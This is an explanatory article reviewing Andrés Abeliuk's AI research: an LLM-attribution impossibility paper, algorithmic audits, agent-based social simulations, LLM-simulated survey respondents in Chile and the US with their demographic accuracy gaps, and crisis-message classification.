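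Ordinary random samples would soon tell the two sources apart. Among 100 random strings, "x" would appear about 38 times on average under one source and 62 or 63 times under the other. An investigator who guessed the source by checking only whether "x" made up at least half of the strings would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The impossibility depends entirely on letting an adversary choose the order of examples, which makes the frequencies meaningless. Without frequencies, two sources that can produce the same strings are indistinguishable almost by definition.

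The authors acknowledged that random sampling would change the result, but in their summary Cebrian and colleagues described attribution in realistic settings as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". The theorem doesn't support this if the data are random samples, because enough of them will always distinguish a finite number of sources with different probabilities. Considering the worst case is reasonable, since attackers have no reason to supply a fair sample. But a shortage of text is probably a more ordinary obstacle, because a single "x" favours one source over the other by only 5 to 3.

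### Counting the candidates

The second half of the paper estimates how many models an investigator might have to consider. The authors used the 359 language models and 112 datasets listed in Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford University catalogue, as of January 2025. They counted each model once and added a variant for every pairing of an openly available model with a dataset. The total rose from about ten in 2019 to over 30,000 by 2025, doubling roughly every six months. If each variant can combine up to three datasets, the total approaches ten million and doubles about every three and a half months.

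These figures count possible models, most of which nobody has built. The growth is fast partly because of the method. The total is roughly the number of open models times the number of datasets, so it quadruples in a year if both numbers double. The catalogue also leaves out private data, so the figure isn't a firm upper limit.

The brute-force approach is to calculate how likely a text is under every documented model. The authors estimated that this would take about 1.3 seconds for a text of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, at peak speed. Doing the same for everything people in the United States generate with AI in a year would take about 200 years.

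Few investigators would need to check a whole country's output. By the same optimistic arithmetic, checking one text against even 30,000 variants of similar average size would take about two minutes. For tracing a single suspicious text, access is a bigger obstacle than computing power, because outsiders can't run the calculation on the many models that are closed.

Cebrian and colleagues concluded that developers should build in traceability from the start, for example with cryptographic signatures or watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. They also considered limiting the number of models available to the public, though they doubted that anyone could enforce this worldwide. By their theorem, a limit wouldn't be enough, since identification can fail with only two models. But it would probably help in practice, because statistical tests are easier with fewer candidate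 models. This is a reason to think that statistics is a better guide than Gold's criterion to how hard tracing is.

### Abeliuk's own statements on AI risk

Because both papers are joint work, it is hard to tell how much of either reflects Abeliuk's own views. Cebrian and Telle had already reached their main conclusion about attribution and called for regulation before he joined. The journal version adds the two-source theorem and the count of variants, but nothing public shows which of the three contributed them.

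His website gives a slightly better idea of his emphasis. It lists the attribution paper under another title, *The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025), with an abstract about the doubling of candidate models and the 200 years of computing. The abstract omits the theorems and calls tracing "increasingly impossible", which is a weaker claim than a proof of impossibility. It names cyberattacks and disinformation as the dangers. The Max Planck Society's press release on containment names Abeliuk as a co-author but quotes only Cebrian and Rahwan.

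Abeliuk does not appear to have made any statement of his own about superintelligence, in English or Spanish, although a local interview could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest is a 2021 history of AI that he wrote with Claudio Gutiérrez, a professor in his department, for the department's magazine, Revista Bits de Ciencia. The limitations they discuss are practical: neural networks need enormous amounts of data and computing power, can reproduce the biases in their data, and are hard to interpret.

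They end with six groups of ethical questions, on the economy, society, human behaviour, the environment, military uses and superintelligence. Under superintelligence they cite the containment paper and ask what rights and duties "these robots" will have, who is responsible for developing and using them, and what decisions they will be allowed to make in human affairs. They don't answer these questions or discuss whether people could control such machines. If anything, they assume in the question about decisions that people will still set the limits, which is odd given that they cite the containment paper.

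## Audits and simulations of online behaviour and public opinion

Most of Abeliuk's work on AI is empirical, unlike the two impossibility papers, which rest on theorems about all possible systems. Some of it consists of algorithmic audits, which test from outside whether a system treats groups or content differently. The University of Chile's list of his papers includes *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* (2021), which he wrote with Nathan Bartley, Ferrara and Lerman. Twitter used an algorithm to choose and order the posts in a user's timeline, and outsiders couldn't inspect it. Auditors can test such an algorithm by setting up accounts, choosing whom each one follows, and comparing the posts the site shows it with everything those people posted. If the site consistently favours certain posts, such as those that are already popular, the algorithm is probably the cause.

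A year later, Abeliuk and six co-authors published *Large-scale Agent-based Simulations of Online Social Networks*. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and researchers observe their joint behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare this to a flock of starlings, which moves like a single organism although each bird only responds to its neighbours. In a model of a social network, the agents are users, and the rules might set how likely each one is to post, reply or share. Researchers can change a rule and rerun the simulation, which they can't do with a real platform. But different rules can produce the same overall pattern, so a realistic result doesn't show that the rules are right.

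LLMs offer a way to avoid writing such rules by hand. A researcher can describe a person to the model and ask it to behave as that person would. Abeliuk has used opinion surveys to test how accurately LLMs do this.

### Simulated respondents in Chile and the United States

A simulated respondent is an LLM given a person's characteristics and prompted to answer a survey question as that person. If the answers were reliable, they could replace or supplement some expensive polling. Abeliuk, Vanessa Gaete and Naim Bro released a preprint on simulated respondents in January 2025, and the University of Chile lists the journal version as published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026.

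In the preprint, the researchers asked the models to predict answers that real people had already given in public surveys. The questions covered presidential vote and views on abortion in both countries, and Chileans' vote in a constitutional referendum. Each prompt described one respondent's gender, age, region, race or Indigenous status, education, income, religion and politics. The prompt format that worked best overall was in English, included five randomly chosen examples and asked the model to reason step by step. Switching to Spanish improved some models' predictions and worsened others'.

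They measured accuracy, the share of people whose answer the model predicted correctly, and Jensen–Shannon similarity, which compares the overall split of predicted answers with the actual split. If 60 out of 100 people support a proposal and the model predicts 60 supporters, the similarity is 1, even if many of the predicted supporters are not actual supporters. The models did better on this measure than on individual accuracy, which is encouraging for pollsters because they mostly want totals.

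Llama-13B, an open model from Meta, performed best overall, ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Mistral. It predicted 88% of US presidential votes but only 69% of Chilean ones. To find out why, the researchers removed some of the characteristics from the prompts.

| Accuracy of Llama-13B | All characteristics | No political ones | Only political ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US presidential vote | 88% | 61% | 87% |
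| Chilean presidential vote | 69% | 54% | 59% |
| US view on abortion | 63% | 50% | 55% |
| Chilean view on abortion | 51% | 47% | 43% |
| Chilean referendum | 63% | 49% | 53% |

Without political information, the accuracy gap between the countries shrinks from 19 points to 7 for the presidential vote and from 12 to 3 for abortion. So most of the American advantage comes from how the model uses a person's politics. The researchers took this as a sign that Chile is less politicised, and said that the model depends on political variables in the US but not in Chile. The second claim seems wrong, since accuracy on the Chilean presidential vote also falls by 15 points without them.

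The two countries differ in which political facts matter. In the US, removing either party or ideology from the prompt lowers performance by only 3 to 5 points, presumably because each can be inferred from the other. In Chile, removing party lowers it by 2 points and removing ideology by 16. This would make sense if many Chileans place themselves on the left or right without feeling attached to a party.

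### Is Chile harder to predict, or does the model know it less well?

The researchers concluded that the models do worse on Chile because their training data are centred on the United States. But Chilean votes might be harder to predict from a list of characteristics, whatever data a model is trained on. To allow for this, the researchers compared the LLMs with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. They treated its accuracy as the highest achievable with the same information.

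By this standard, Llama-13B reached 0.96 of the possible accuracy on the US presidential vote and 0.77 on the Chilean one. These ratios imply that the random forest scored about 92% in the US and 90% in Chile. If Chilean votes are almost as predictable as American ones, Llama-13B must be missing something about Chile.

The researchers fitted the random forest to the same people whose answers it then predicted. A random forest can partly memorise its training data, especially when few people share the same combination of characteristics, so a high score may be weak evidence of how predictable a new person would be.

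This could matter a lot for the abortion question, where the random forest scored 0.97 in Chile and 0.70 in the US. It seems unlikely that a dozen or so characteristics almost completely determine Chileans' views on abortion but not Americans'. Dividing Llama-13B's raw accuracy by these scores gives 0.53 in Chile and 0.90 in the US, which widens the gap from 12 points to 37. Part of that larger gap probably comes from the baseline. Fitting the random forest to some respondents and testing it on others would have given a fairer comparison.

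The raw 19-point gap in the presidential vote is large and doesn't depend on the baseline. It is unclear how much of it comes from the model's lack of knowledge about Chile and how much from the looser link between Chileans' characteristics and their votes. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which used answers from the same US election survey, warns that ideology predicts Americans' votes so strongly that it can hide how well a model simulates people. A model that has learned little more than that conservatives vote Republican would look impressive in the US but mediocre in a country with looser party ties.

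Fine-tuning on Chilean surveys also gives only limited support to the training-data explanation. It raised accuracy on the Chilean presidential vote from 69% to 71%, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the original overall. One might expect a larger gain if missing information about Chile were the main problem. But this was one attempt with one method, and the researchers thought it had pushed the model towards particular answers.

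### Which groups the model predicted worse

A model that is accurate on average could still be much less accurate for some groups. The researchers tested for this using logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a correct prediction while holding the others constant. The table below shows their estimates as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

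| Odds of a correct prediction | Chile | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | 0.79* | 1.01 |
| Oldest group compared with youngest | 0.68* | 1.12 |
| Low education compared with high | 0.60* | 0.88 |
| Religious compared with not religious | 0.79* | 0.79 |
| Low income compared with high | 0.99 | 0.61* |
| Left-wing compared with no political identity | 2.97* | 2.94* |
| Right-wing compared with no political identity | 3.16* | 1.27 |

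A ratio of 0.60 means that if the model is correct for 60% of highly educated Chileans, it would be correct for roughly 47% of otherwise similar Chileans with little education. In the raw figures for Chile, accuracy ranged from 74% for young men to 51% for the oldest women.

The contrast between the countries is less clear than it looks from the significance markers. The ratio for religious people is the same in both countries but significant only in Chile. The US estimate for education is so imprecise that the true gap could be as large as the Chilean one. The preprint's discussion also describes a pronounced bias against non-white women in the US, but the result behind this claim isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.081). The discussion also counts left-wing American women among those the model serves badly, although the model predicted them unusually well in the preprint's own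 regression.

In the Chilean results, the model predicted non-religious women about as well as non-religious men, but religious women's odds of a correct prediction were about a third lower than religious men's. It predicted religious men at least as well as other men, so the lower accuracy found separately for women and for religious people seems to come mostly from religious women.

Education follows a similar pattern. The gap was large among left-wing Chileans and close to zero among those with no political identity. Left-wing Chileans who were religious were also harder to predict than those who weren't. One possible reading is that the model associates being on the left with being educated and secular, and so makes mistakes about left-wing people who aren't. This fits Larooij and Törnberg's observation that LLMs asked to impersonate people often exaggerate stereotypes. But the study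 focused on interactions that turned out to be significant, so some of them could be due to chance.

When the journal version came out, Abeliuk named the same four Chilean groups: women, older people, religious people and those with less education. According to El Ciudadano's *Study Shows AI Models Less Accurate in Predicting Public Opinion in Chile* (2026), he said that the models have no prejudices of their own but learn from data that may reflect real inequalities. He called for models better adapted to "the cultural and social diversity of countries like ours". *Sesgo en la IA* (Mardones, 2026), a magazine report apparently about the same study, claims in its headline that predictive models discriminate against Chilean women. That goes further than the finding that the model predicts their answers less accurately. The lower accuracy would become discrimination in practice if someone used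 the simulated answers to decide what women want.

### Later tests of simulated respondents

The preprint's models date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old for this field. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) tested somewhat newer models on a Chilean survey of 1,482 people, interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. They first gave 13 models a single question about the state of the economy, with unimpressive results. They then gave four of the models 16 questions, with and without information about each respondent's politics.

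On questions about trust in institutions such as the police, the courts and political parties, accuracy was above 0.90, so a model can do very well on some Chilean questions. But there was no American comparison, and answers about trust may be easy to predict. If nearly everyone distrusts political parties, a model can score highly by giving the same answer for everyone. The researchers also reported high F1-scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and give some protection against this problem. Two consultancies funded the work, which is a mild reason for caution, although the researchers stressed that performance varied a lot between questions.

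Their simulated answers were closest to the real ones for people aged 45 to 59, whereas in Abeliuk's preprint accuracy in Chile fell steadily with age. The two studies used different questions and models, so neither refutes the other, but it would be premature to treat the age gap as a general property of LLMs.

The education gap looks more robust, because it also appeared in models other than Llama-13B. *Implicit bias in digital health* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 on attitudes to public health, and all four represented people with a university education more faithfully than those with less. For GPT-5, the median scores were 0.65 and 0.58 respectively. None of the models showed a significant difference between men and women. These models now have successors.

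*Machine Bias* challenges the idea that social bias explains the errors at all. It found that LLMs' answers vary too little on each topic, and that the direction of the error changes randomly from one topic to the next. The comparison between Chile and the US rests on only two matched questions, so one country could come out ahead on both by chance. Testing more matched questions would help settle this more than testing another model on the same two.

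### Simulated conversations and crisis messages

Simulating a conversation is harder than predicting a survey answer because each reply depends on earlier ones. *Simulating Conversations on Social Media with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Jeon, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides this task between an agent-based model and an LLM. Abeliuk was the last of the paper's eight authors.

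The agent-based model generates the structure of the conversation before the LLM writes any text. It determines who interacts with whom, the type of interaction and each agent's stance on the topic. The system then turns these outputs into prompts. For instance, if the structure has one agent replying to another and disagreeing, the system prompts the LLM to write a reply that disagrees. Because the LLM doesn't control how the discussion unfolds, researchers can vary the structure and the wording separately.

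Jeon and colleagues compared the simulated threads with human conversations, using measures of style and measures computed by other models. The simulated threads resembled the human ones in several respects but differed in how easily a model could predict the next word. LLMs commonly have difficulty matching human writing, and Larooij and Törnberg describe LLM text as often too polite, wordy and eloquent to pass for ordinary human text.

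The team also framed some simulated conversations around true information and others around false information, and those about false information had a more negative overall tone. This is a finding about the simulation, not about how people react to misinformation. LLMs are trained on a great deal of research on social media, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may simply reproduce effects described there. The negative tone could also come from the structure of the conversations, if agents disagree more often when the content is false. The comparison with human threads suggests that the style is fairly realistic, but it doesn't establish that the simulation responds to false content for the same reasons as people do.

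Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLMs may make agent-based models harder to validate. The rules in older models were crude, but anyone could read them. With an LLM, it is virtually impossible to determine why a prompt led to a particular reply, and the same prompt can produce different replies. The system's separate structure avoids part of this problem because its rules remain open to inspection, but the text still comes from a model that nobody can fully explain.

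Abeliuk's work with Sánchez and Poblete on disaster messages is more practical. Their 2025 paper in *ACM Transactions on the Web* covers zero-shot classification, in which the model gets only a description of the categories, and few-shot classification, in which it also gets a handful of labelled examples. Conventional classifiers usually need many more examples, which are hard to get in the first hours of an earthquake or flood. The team's 2023 paper addressed the same shortage by using labelled data from other languages and other kinds of crisis. Classification is easier to check than a simulated conversation, because researchers can compare the model's labels with those people give to the same messages.
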